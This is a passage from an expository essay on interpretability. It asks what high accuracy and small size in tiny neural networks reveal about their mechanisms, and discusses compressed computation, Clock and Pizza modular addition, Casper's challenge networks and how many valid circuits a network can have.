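A defender of the deflationary explanation could reply that these tasks do have low-dimensional structure, because a short rule produces every label. Finding the second-largest number in a sequence of any length requires remembering only the two largest numbers so far and their positions. The task also has symmetries, since reordering the numbers moves the answer's position in the same way, and multiplying them all by a positive number or adding the same amount to each leaves that position unchanged.

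The reply is right that tiny networks need some kind of regularity. If each of the 432 weights takes 32 bits, the network can compute at most 2¹³⁸²⁴ different functions. There are about 2³³²¹⁹ ways to label 10,000 sequences with one of ten positions each, so the network cannot reproduce most of these labelings, whatever its weights. It can reach 95.3% accuracy with so few parameters partly because the rule is short.

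But a short rule differs from all four meanings of low-dimensional structure set out earlier. The covariance matrix doesn't reveal it, and no projection onto a few directions captures it. To use it, a network has to compare numbers and store the results, which is more complex than projecting the data and applying a simple rule. Anyone who makes this reply therefore gives up the second premise, that the useful directions are the leading components, and the conclusion that a tiny network only projects the data.

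Binary addition supports the reply better. The sum of the two numbers is a projection onto a single direction in the space of the 16 input bits, and it determines all eight output bits. The rule for getting the output bits from the sum is simple if we allow sine waves, since it takes only one per bit. But as in the parity example, a rule built from thresholds would have to switch many times, here 510 times to get the lowest bit right. The direction has no more variance than any other, so the network had to find it from the labels.

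The claim that tiny networks reach high accuracy by exploiting low-dimensional structure is almost impossible to refute if "low-dimensional" means only that a task has a short description. A trained network with 432 parameters is a description, in 432 numbers, of what it computes, so every task that a tiny network performs well has a short approximate description. We can test the claim if we name a particular regularity and check whether the network uses it.

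The symmetries of the second-largest task allow such a check. Because the network has no biases, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies every hidden value and every score by that number, so its answer never changes. The architecture guarantees this symmetry, so the network didn't have to learn it. Adding the same amount to every input also leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it can remove a signal the network normally uses. If we subtract 5 from all ten numbers, almost every sequence becomes entirely negative, so units 2 and 4 stay near zero and no longer track the maximum. At least these two units follow a rule that suits typical Gaussian sequences and is narrower than the short rule that defines the task.

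## A 50-neuron network that seemed to compute 100 functions

The AlgZoo networks show that researchers can underestimate a small network by assuming it only projects its input, but they can also overestimate one. In 2025, a network with 50 hidden units, or neurons, seemed to compute 100 functions at once, though its good score came from unintended structure in its targets.

### The network and its baseline

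Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tested a method that splits a network's weights into parts, each meant to correspond to one mechanism. As a test case, they trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, where the target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average one input is nonzero. The inputs are independent and have equal variance, so no principal component explains more of the variance than any other.

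A fixed random matrix turns the 100 inputs into a list of 1,000 numbers. Fifty ReLU neurons take this list as input and add their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix turns the sum into 100 outputs. A residual connection carries the list past the neurons and supplies the xᵢ part of each target, at least approximately, so the neurons seem to have only the 100 ReLU functions left to compute. The neurons' weights are equivalent to 10,000 weights acting directly on the inputs and outputs, so the network is narrow but has too many parameters to fall in the tiny range.

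One neuron can compute one ReLU function exactly. The obvious strategy is therefore to compute 50 of the functions and ignore the other 50. For an ignored function, the error is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so its average square is

½ × ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667.

The other half of the functions have no error, so the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833, per active input. (The loss here is the mean squared error over the outputs, divided by the probability that an input is active.) The trained network's loss was about 0.06.

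Computing only half the functions could not explain that number, and the network didn't seem to favour any half. Each of the 100 inputs, when set to 1, produced an output of about 1.6 instead of the target of 2. Several neurons contributed to each output. The decomposition method also found a separate part of the weights for each function, and removing the parts unrelated to a function barely changed its output.

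Theory also made the result plausible. Neurons can serve several functions if those functions are rarely needed at the same time. Researchers call this computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a network that uses it to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs, up to a small error. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit) proves that for a broad class of such problems, the minimum number of neurons grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of functions. That lower bound easily allows for 100 functions in 50 neurons.

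Braun and colleagues had doubts of their own. They suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead. (Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, uses the same name for networks trained on the AND task.)

### The extra term in the targets

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the residual connection. A post with the same title appeared in June 2025.

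If W is the fixed random matrix, the residual connection contributes WᵀWx to the output. This would equal x if the columns of W were perpendicular to one another, but random columns are only nearly perpendicular. The neurons therefore have to supply the ReLU functions and also correct the difference. Their target is

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW.

The columns of W have length 1, so the diagonal of M is zero. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the inner product of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions, typically about 0.03 in size. M is called the mixing matrix because it adds a little of every input to the target of every other output.

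Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with a single layer of 50 neurons and put M directly into the targets, which let them change M. This simpler network reproduced the earlier results. A random symmetric M gave almost exactly the same losses as the original M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. As they increased the typical size σ of random entries in M, the loss fell until σ reached about 0.03, and then rose again.

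A loss of 0.06 could have come from shared neurons or from some use of the mixing matrix, M. If shared neurons produced the advantage, it should survive without M. The experiments above are evidence against this, but M may only have helped training find a good solution that would also work on targets without M. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M, then continued training it without M. The loss immediately returned to the level of the simple strategy, so the network's advantage depended on M being in the targets.

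They also compared the neurons' weights with the eigenvectors of M. Both the input and output weights lay mostly in the span of the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, of which there are about 50. Multiplying the two weight matrices together, without the ReLU, gave a linear map that preserved roughly the top 50 directions and strongly shrank the rest.

### Why 50 neurons favour the top 50 directions

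The 50 neurons can only produce outputs in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space, as in Bourlard and Kamp's bound for autoencoders. How well they can do therefore depends on the best rank-50 approximation of a matrix.

We can write any matrix T as

s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's are perpendicular directions of length 1 in output space, the v's are perpendicular directions of length 1 in input space, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are never negative. The squares of all the entries of T add up to s₁² + s₂² + …. The best approximation of T by a matrix of rank k or less keeps the k terms with the largest singular values, for the same reason that the best linear autoencoder keeps the k leading components. Its squared error is the sum of the remaining sⱼ².

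When a single input is active and positive, the target is that input's value times the matching column of I + M. With clean targets, this matrix is the identity, so all 100 singular values are 1. Any rank-50 approximation therefore has a squared error of at least 50, or ½ per input. Half of the active inputs are positive, and the positive ones have a mean square of ⅓, so the loss is at least ½ × ½ × ⅓ = 1/12.

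This is the same 0.0833 as before, but it is now a lower limit on the loss of every 50-neuron network, including one that shares its neurons among all 100 functions. When several inputs can be active at once, each with probability p, the limit is 1/12 − p/32, or 0.0830 at p = 0.01. A loss of 0.06 was therefore impossible on the ReLU functions alone, and squared error could not have rewarded the network for sharing neurons.

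(The p/32 is what a network can save by giving ignored outputs a constant value close to their average. Bhagat and colleagues saw this in networks trained with p above about 0.2, and matched their losses with a network built by hand.)

The mixing matrix M gives the directions different singular values. For example, with two functions and one neuron, if each input adds half its value to the other output's target, I + M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and singular values 1.5 and 0.5. Its best rank-1 approximation has all four entries equal to 0.75. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sends 0.75 of the result to both outputs matches this approximation for positive inputs. For negative inputs, the neuron outputs zero, so it leaves out the mixing term.

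| One active input at a time | Clean targets | Mixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values for positive inputs | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Squared error left by the best rank-1 approximation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Squared error for negative inputs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss per active input | 0.083 | 0.063 |

This neuron's two outputs are always equal, so it doesn't compute two separate functions, yet its loss still falls below 0.083. Its input weights can also be split into one part for x₁ and another for x₂, and removing either part doesn't change the response to the other input. Finding 100 separable parts in the larger network is therefore weak evidence that it computed 100 functions well.

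In the larger network, I + M multiplies each eigenvector of M by 1 plus its eigenvalue, so the largest singular values of I + M come from the most positive eigenvalues of M. About half of the 100 eigenvalues are positive. This is why the best 50 directions are the ones that Bhagat and colleagues found in the weights. If the neurons had been approximating M alone, the weights would also have included directions with large negative eigenvalues.

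We can also estimate the loss. For a random symmetric M, the negative eigenvalues average about −8.5σ, and the mean square of all the eigenvalues is about 100σ². If the neurons achieve the best rank-50 approximation for positive inputs and stay off for negative ones, the loss is about

0.083 − 1.4σ + 25σ².

At the original network's σ of 0.032, the formula gives a loss of 0.064, close to the trained network's. The predicted loss is lowest near σ = 0.028, which also fits the fall and rise that Bhagat and colleagues measured, although their random matrices were not symmetric. The estimate leaves out interference between several active inputs and any use of neurons for negative inputs.

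Bhagat and colleagues say they did not fully reverse-engineer the network, and they qualify the claim in their paper's title with "probably". They noticed that the trained input weights were mostly non-negative and that both weight matrices had only a few large entries. They then built a network by hand by factoring M into two thinner matrices, one with no negative entries. Its loss was below 0.0833 for a range of σ but higher than the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse.

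### Raising the errors to the fourth power

The negative result concerned one network and one measure of error. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), the latter also an author of both earlier papers, removed the residual connection, so that the targets were exactly ReLU(x), and gave each input a 2% chance of being active. The 50 neurons still learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but they learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

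The example with one neuron and two functions shows why a high exponent favours many small errors over a few large ones. If the neuron computes one function and ignores the other, an input of 1 causes an error of 0 or 1, depending on which input it is. If it sends half its value to each output, every such input causes two errors of ½. The total squared error averages ½ either way. With fourth powers, the first strategy still averages ½, but the second gives only 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

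Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the errors were spread by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 functions' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 when half the functions have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for squared error and 0.031 for the fourth power of the error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave low ratios, so the effect isn't specific to the fourth power.

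The trained weights have a simple pattern. Each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it connects to with a weight of about 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords share about half a neuron on average. A positive input switches on the neurons in its codeword and a negative input leaves them off, as a ReLU function requires. The output weights are almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Each output mostly adds up the activations of the neurons in its own input's codeword.

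To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the hidden values that one input produced onto the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the one belonging to the second codeword, so the choice of neurons determines which output responds. The test is easier to pass than it sounds because the weights within a codeword are all fairly similar, but it does check how changing the network's activity affects its output.

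As a stronger test, the researchers rebuilt the network. They kept the list of codewords but replaced all 10,000 weights using three numbers: one input weight for neurons inside a codeword, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. They also tried codewords that had not come from training, with and without a step that reduced the overlaps between them.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
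|---|---|
| Three numbers, trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half the functions computed, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the functions computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

A complete description needs the three numbers and which neurons are in each codeword. Designed codewords work as well as the trained ones, so a procedure for making them is enough. The last 12 or 13% remains unexplained. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller input weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in those weights. The rest of the variation has no known explanation.

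The random matrix did not cause the original result. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put it back without the residual connection, training produced the same kind of codewords, and the three-number reconstruction again had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. A network with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but they didn't check its weights for codewords.

### The price of sharing neurons

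Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained both kinds of network again on clean targets, with five random starts each. They switched on a few inputs and checked whether exactly the right outputs rose above a threshold. With a single active input, the networks trained on squared error passed only 49% of the time, as we would expect if they compute half the functions. The networks trained on the fourth power of the error always passed with three active inputs, and 84% of the time with four.

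They also proved a limit on how well any linear readout can keep the inputs apart. For 100 inputs and 50 neurons, if each output responds to its own input with slope g, then the squared slopes of the other 99 outputs' unwanted responses add up to at least g² on average. The squared-error loss for one active input is therefore at least

((1 − g)² + g²) / 6.

This is lowest at g = ½, where it again equals 0.0833. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained has a slope of about 0.81, which gives at least 0.115. A steeper slope makes the correct output more accurate but adds small errors to all the other outputs. Those errors contribute little when raised to the fourth power.

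However, Borobia and colleagues found that random, untrained input weights come within about 2% of the smallest possible interference, so coming close to this limit is not evidence of learning.

The measured losses agree with the calculation. Per active input, the squared-error networks had a loss of 0.083 and the fourth-power networks 0.119. The fourth-power networks, which share their neurons among functions, therefore do worse on the score that started the dispute than the squared-error networks, which compute only half the functions. Researchers could tell the mechanisms apart only after changing the targets, the residual connection and the measure of error.

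## What high accuracy does and does not establish about a mechanism

High accuracy rules out every mechanism that could not have achieved it, even when more than one mechanism fits, as in the 50-neuron network. A small parameter count rules out others. Several mechanisms usually remain, and we can't tell from accuracy and parameter count which one the network uses.

### What accuracy and size rule out

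Suppose a network gets 98% of digits right, and all ten digits are equally common. Identifying a digit from scratch takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, where one bit answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain we can still be about the digit once we know the network's answer. For an error rate e, the remaining uncertainty in bits is at most

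h(e) + e log₂ 9, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and e log₂ 9 is the uncertainty about which of the other nine digits is correct if it is wrong. With e = 0.02, these terms are 0.14 and 0.06 bits. At most 0.20 bits of uncertainty about the digit remain, so the answer provides at least 3.1 of the 3.32 bits. The network computes its answer from its hidden values, so these must also carry at least 3.1 bits about the digit, and so must any projection of the image that the network depends on.

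This excludes mechanisms that extract too little information. A network that detected only whether a digit contains a closed loop would get at most one bit from each image. A hidden layer of three on-off units has eight possible states, so the network can give at most eight different answers and reach at most 80% accuracy. But a ReLU unit can take many values, and a single one could in principle carry all 3.32 bits. Fano's inequality therefore sets no minimum number of directions, and it applies equally to directions with high and low variance.

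Another calculation concerns memory. Writing down an arbitrary labelling of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 60,000 × 3.32 bits, or about 199,000. The 702-parameter network from the statistics forum holds 702 × 32 = 22,464 bits if each parameter takes 32, about a ninth as many. It therefore can't be a lookup table for such a labelling, or even come close. For almost every random labelling, no setting of the weights gets more than about 37% of the images right, because there are too few settings to put one near each labelling. (This depends only on the network's size, so it holds even if the claimed 98.2% accuracy turns out to be wrong.)

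The real labels aren't arbitrary, so a network can reproduce most of them in much less memory by using regularities in the images. The calculation rules out nearest-neighbour classification with the full training set, because 22,464 bits can hold only three MNIST images at one byte per pixel. It doesn't show which regularities the network uses. One 8-by-8 template per digit, for example, would fit, since ten templates contain 640 numbers.

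A network's size also rules out mechanisms that need more units than it has. For example, ARC's trained network with 16 hidden units can't be a unit-for-unit copy of the hand-built one with 22. Such counts assume that each step has its own unit. If units can serve several functions, as in the 50-neuron network trained on fourth powers of the error, a small network could carry out more steps than it has units.

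### Equally accurate networks can differ inside

Two networks that each classify 98% of images correctly can disagree on up to 4% of them. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of convolutional networks with about 420,000 parameters on MNIST. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits.

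In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both were at least 97%. These matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of images, and their hidden activations differed. In a longer run with five pairs, 50,000 more training steps didn't remove the difference. New linear classifiers trained on each network's hidden activations did almost equally well when they had 500 examples of each digit, so both networks held much the same information about the label in different forms.

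After 10,000 steps of shared training, the two networks in each pair had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, and they disagreed on a surprisingly high 2.74% of images. If these figures come from the same images, both networks were wrong on at most about 0.17% of them. We would expect more shared mistakes because some MNIST digits are hard to read, so the disagreement figure is worth checking.

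Networks that give the same output for every input can still differ internally. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by p to get a hidden value, then multiplies that value by q. The output equals the input if p = q = 1, and also if p = 100 and q = 0.01. But adding noise of size 1 to the hidden value changes the output by 1 in the first network and by 0.01 in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyzes such differences in deep linear networks, including differences in sensitivity to noise.

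In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, but they differed in how many hidden units carried this parity. To identify those units, the researchers ran a network on two sequences and copied the values of some units from one run to the other. They counted a set of units as carrying the parity if the output then followed the sequence the values came from in more than 90% of cases. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and they show where the networks hold the parity but not how they compute it.

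He and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network and a chain without loops that have the same output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. Tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell the two apart, no matter how many are run. Also recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

A measured accuracy also applies only to images from the same source as the test set. A test set of 10,000 such images measures an accuracy of 98% to within about 0.3 percentage points, but provides little information about accuracy on slanted or off-centre digits. In Friedman and colleagues' bracket experiments, a simplified network matched the original almost perfectly on familiar structures but much less well on new ones.

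### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also reach the same accuracy with calculations that look like different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

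Zhong and colleagues examined two networks with 100% accuracy. Both represented each number by a learned list of values called its embedding. The leading principal components of the embeddings came in pairs, and when plotted on each pair, the numbers lay on a circle, as on a clock face.

One network appeared to use what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, which is one o'clock. A network can find this position from the two original ones with the identity

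cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the corresponding identity for the sine. This requires multiplying values from the two embeddings, which a Transformer's attention layer can do.

The other network had a constant attention pattern, which can't multiply the two positions. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which averages them instead. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the radius from the centre. Doubling this angle gives 30°, again one o'clock. The steps after averaging need only absolute values, which pairs of ReLU units can compute.

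The Pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the average of the positions of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the signal is weak for pairs that nearly are. Several circles with the numbers in different orders can make up for this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

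This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues distinguish the networks. In the network with constant attention, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, but in the other network it didn't. When they kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles (six components), its accuracy was 91.4%, while the Clock network with six components was still 100% accurate.

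These are components of learned embeddings, not of the inputs, which have no leading components if all the numbers are equally common. Still, the example shows a limit of the deflationary explanation. Both networks can perform most or all of their computation with six leading components of their embeddings, but we can't tell from this whether they multiply or average. Even if we confirmed that a digit network uses the leading components of its images, we would still have to find out what it does with them.

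The Clock and Pizza algorithms also don't cover all the networks that succeeded. Among the one-layer Transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples, only 34% had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms to later work.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm after all, and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They grouped the neurons that work with the same circle and analysed each group as a whole. In both of Zhong and colleagues' published networks, the values entering these neurons formed nearly the same disc, the shape we get by adding the two positions. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. *Uncovering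 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already described the Clock and Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract method.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that keep the two numbers separate at first, which formed a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. They place both shapes in one family because the disc is a projection of the torus. Someone with a stricter standard might count two algorithms. Accuracy can't settle this, because both disputed networks always give the right answer.

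### Two networks with hidden labelling rules

In 2023, the AI researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks as a challenge. He kept the rules behind their training labels secret and asked readers to work out the rules and how the networks computed their answers.

One convolutional network sorted MNIST images into two classes with 95.58% accuracy. That score is compatible with any rule a network can learn fairly well, such as odd versus even. Casper also gave a hint, an image of a 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule, and Casper confirmed it. To apply it, we subtract ½ from the brightness of each pixel in the hint image, measured from 0 to 1. We then multiply each result by the pixel at the same position in a new image and add up the products. Ink raises the total where it overlaps the 1 and lowers it elsewhere. Images with a total between −17,305 and −7,762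 belong to class 0. All others belong to class 1, which therefore contains both the images most like the 1 and those least like it.

This rule matched 96.2% of the network's answers, but that is weak evidence about the mechanism. The rule produced the labels and the network was about 96% accurate, so the two would agree about that often however the network worked.

Tests inside the network give better evidence about its mechanism than accuracy does. In a layer of 200 neurons, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 that responded to images like the 1, 31 that responded to images unlike it, and 121 that seemed to do nothing. They disabled a group by setting each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset. Disabling the 31 reduced performance to chance on images unlike the 1 but hardly affected performance on images like it, and disabling the 48 did the opposite. They then replaced each neuron's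 value with its value on another image, chosen so that the network's answer should stay the same if their account was right. 93–94% of the answers did stay the same, so the account covers most of the network's behaviour but not all.

This network fits much of the deflationary explanation, since the label depends on a single direction in pixel space and the rule needs only two thresholds. The direction may also resemble the first principal component of MNIST's pixels. The hint image was at one extreme of the network's activations and a picture of a 0 was at the other, and that component also separates 1s from 0s. This resemblance has not been tested, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn computed components of the activations, not of the pixels.

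Casper's other network was a Transformer that read two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave one of two labels. A short piece of code defined the labels by dividing the grid of 12,769 pairs into regions, some with curved boundaries. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover this code from the network. In Casper's summary, the network seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones instead of developing a coherent algorithm. About half of the pairs were in the training data, so most test points had close neighbours with known labels. A network can do well on such a test without following the rule in the code.

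Another researcher later analysed the Transformer and gave a different account. He or she found groups of neurons that each favoured one label over part of a row of the grid, such as the left or right end. Four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer were enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers. The researcher suggested that the two accounts might be compatible, because the network could combine these row patterns systematically but find the boundaries by approximate matching. The network's errors clustered near the curved boundaries, which fits this suggestion. Agreement of 98.7% doesn't prove the account, and the researcher didn't claim to have confirmed it independently.

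### From "a projection would be enough" to "the network uses one"

Written out, the inference behind the deflationary explanation is:

1. A projection onto the leading components and a simple rule reach a certain accuracy.
2. The network's accuracy is no higher than that.
3. If a network could get its accuracy in this way, it does.

Therefore the network projects its input onto the leading components and applies a simple rule.

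Premise 1 holds on MNIST for accuracies up to about 97% and fails for photographs with many classes. Premise 2 is easy to check, and it fails for networks that score 98% or 99%, at least against the simple methods people have tried. Even where Premise 2 holds, the network and the simple method can give different answers on some images, and the projection doesn't explain the network's answers on those images.

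The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which has the least support. The same reasoning would imply that every MNIST network with 97% accuracy averages blocks of pixels, since 64 such averages are enough to reach about 98.5%. Many sets of directions can be enough for the same task, and a network doesn't have to use all of them.

Gradient descent often, but not always, learns faster along the leading components. Even where it does, defending premise 3 still requires a test of the trained network.

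The conclusion can also seem better supported than it is because "uses a projection" can mean using any projection or using one onto the leading components. The 784–16–10 network must use some projection because of its shape, but that projection need not be onto the leading components. Soucy's test of a similar network on projected images is better evidence for the conclusion.

### From high accuracy to a sophisticated algorithm

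The opposite inference also has a weak step:

1. The network has high accuracy.
2. Only a sophisticated algorithm could reach that accuracy on this task.

Therefore the network runs a sophisticated algorithm.

This conclusion follows from the premises, but people often accept premise 2 because the task looks hard or because they would solve it in a sophisticated way themselves. A linear classifier gets about 92% of MNIST digits right, although recognising handwriting seems to require finding strokes and loops. Interpolation might predict Casper's grid labels nearly as well as reconstructing the rule behind them, which had seemed necessary. The 50-neuron network scored well because of unintended structure in the targets.

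Good baselines or a proof can make Premise 2 credible. On MNIST-1D, the convolutional network scores so far above logistic regression that it must be doing something no linear rule can do. On the second-largest task, rules that use only five of the ten numbers can't exceed 60% accuracy, so ARC's trained network must use more than five.

High accuracy can show at most that some class of simple mechanisms is too weak to reach it. The network may still use a different algorithm from the one we have in mind. A binary-addition network, for example, did not pass carries from bit to bit as its author had expected. Its method and the expected one both always give the right answer, so perfect accuracy could not show which one the network used.

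### Whether small size makes the mechanism easier to find

Someone defending either inference could reply that tiny networks are a special case because they can implement fewer mechanisms and researchers can inspect every weight. On this view, we can at least conclude from a tiny network's high score that it has a mechanism worth finding and that researchers could find it.

Research on vision offers good support for this. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (*Nature*, 2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues built a 60-million-parameter network to predict how neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, respond to images. They then compressed it into models with comparable accuracy and 5,000 times fewer parameters, or about 12,000 each, slightly fewer than the 784–16–10 network has.

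The compact models were small enough to study in detail. Their early filters were similar, but each model combined the shared features differently. In a model of a neuron that responds to dots, Cowley and colleagues traced how the features were combined and derived a hypothesis about the circuit behind such neurons in the brain. In Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision*, Matt Smith, one of the researchers, also describes the models as a source of intuition and of hypotheses to test in the lab.

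High accuracy made these compact models worth studying, but identifying their mechanism required looking inside them. The original network and the brain may compute the same predictions differently, so the circuit remains a hypothesis about V4 until someone tests it there.

A small network can also have more than one good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units, and only 18 weights plus biases, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. By removing different parts of the network, they found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that still gave every correct answer on their own. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates.

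If a mechanism means a network's full sequence of internal computations, it is unique, and we can write it down for a network this small. Shorter descriptions of it are ambiguous. Suppose a unit computes the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". These two readings can lead to different logical accounts of the whole network.

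Some of the ambiguity is less serious. If a network averages the results of two copies of a calculation, each copy alone and the two together count as three perfect circuits, but there is only one kind of calculation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a related point in its title. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. We therefore can't infer the number of different mechanisms from the number of circuits.

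The results of Méloux and colleagues partly support the reply about small size. The median number of circuit readings fell from 910,000 in networks with hidden layers five units wide to 38 in networks with layers two units wide, but no network in this experiment had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished 0s from 1s in MNIST, they isolated the last few layers, which were only three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

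More explanations also fit a network when we allow more ways of matching them to it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can fit any network perfectly if we can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables in any way we like. In its experiments, even networks with random weights gave nearly perfect matches. A match therefore means little unless we limit the translation's complexity, just as a count of relevant directions means little unless we limit the rule's complexity.

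The evidence is mixed on whether a behaviour in a language model has a unique circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Its argument relies on the enormous number of possible circuits in a large network, so it is weaker for tiny ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. He et al. found a clearer case of uniqueness in five language models that differed only in their random starts. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the answer in a test about names in a sentence.

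Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. Judging explanations by that goal is reasonable for many purposes, but it gives less support to the deflationary explanation that a network uses only the leading components. An equally good explanation in terms of other directions would undermine that claim.

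A narrow claim can be easier to settle than a complete explanation. He et al. tested 223 specific claims about language models, mostly about which parts carry an answer, and confirmed 220 by changing activations and observing the output. Similarly, we can test whether the 784–16–10 network keeps at least 95% of its answers when we swap the 744 later coordinates between images, even if what its hidden units compute can be described in thousands of ways.
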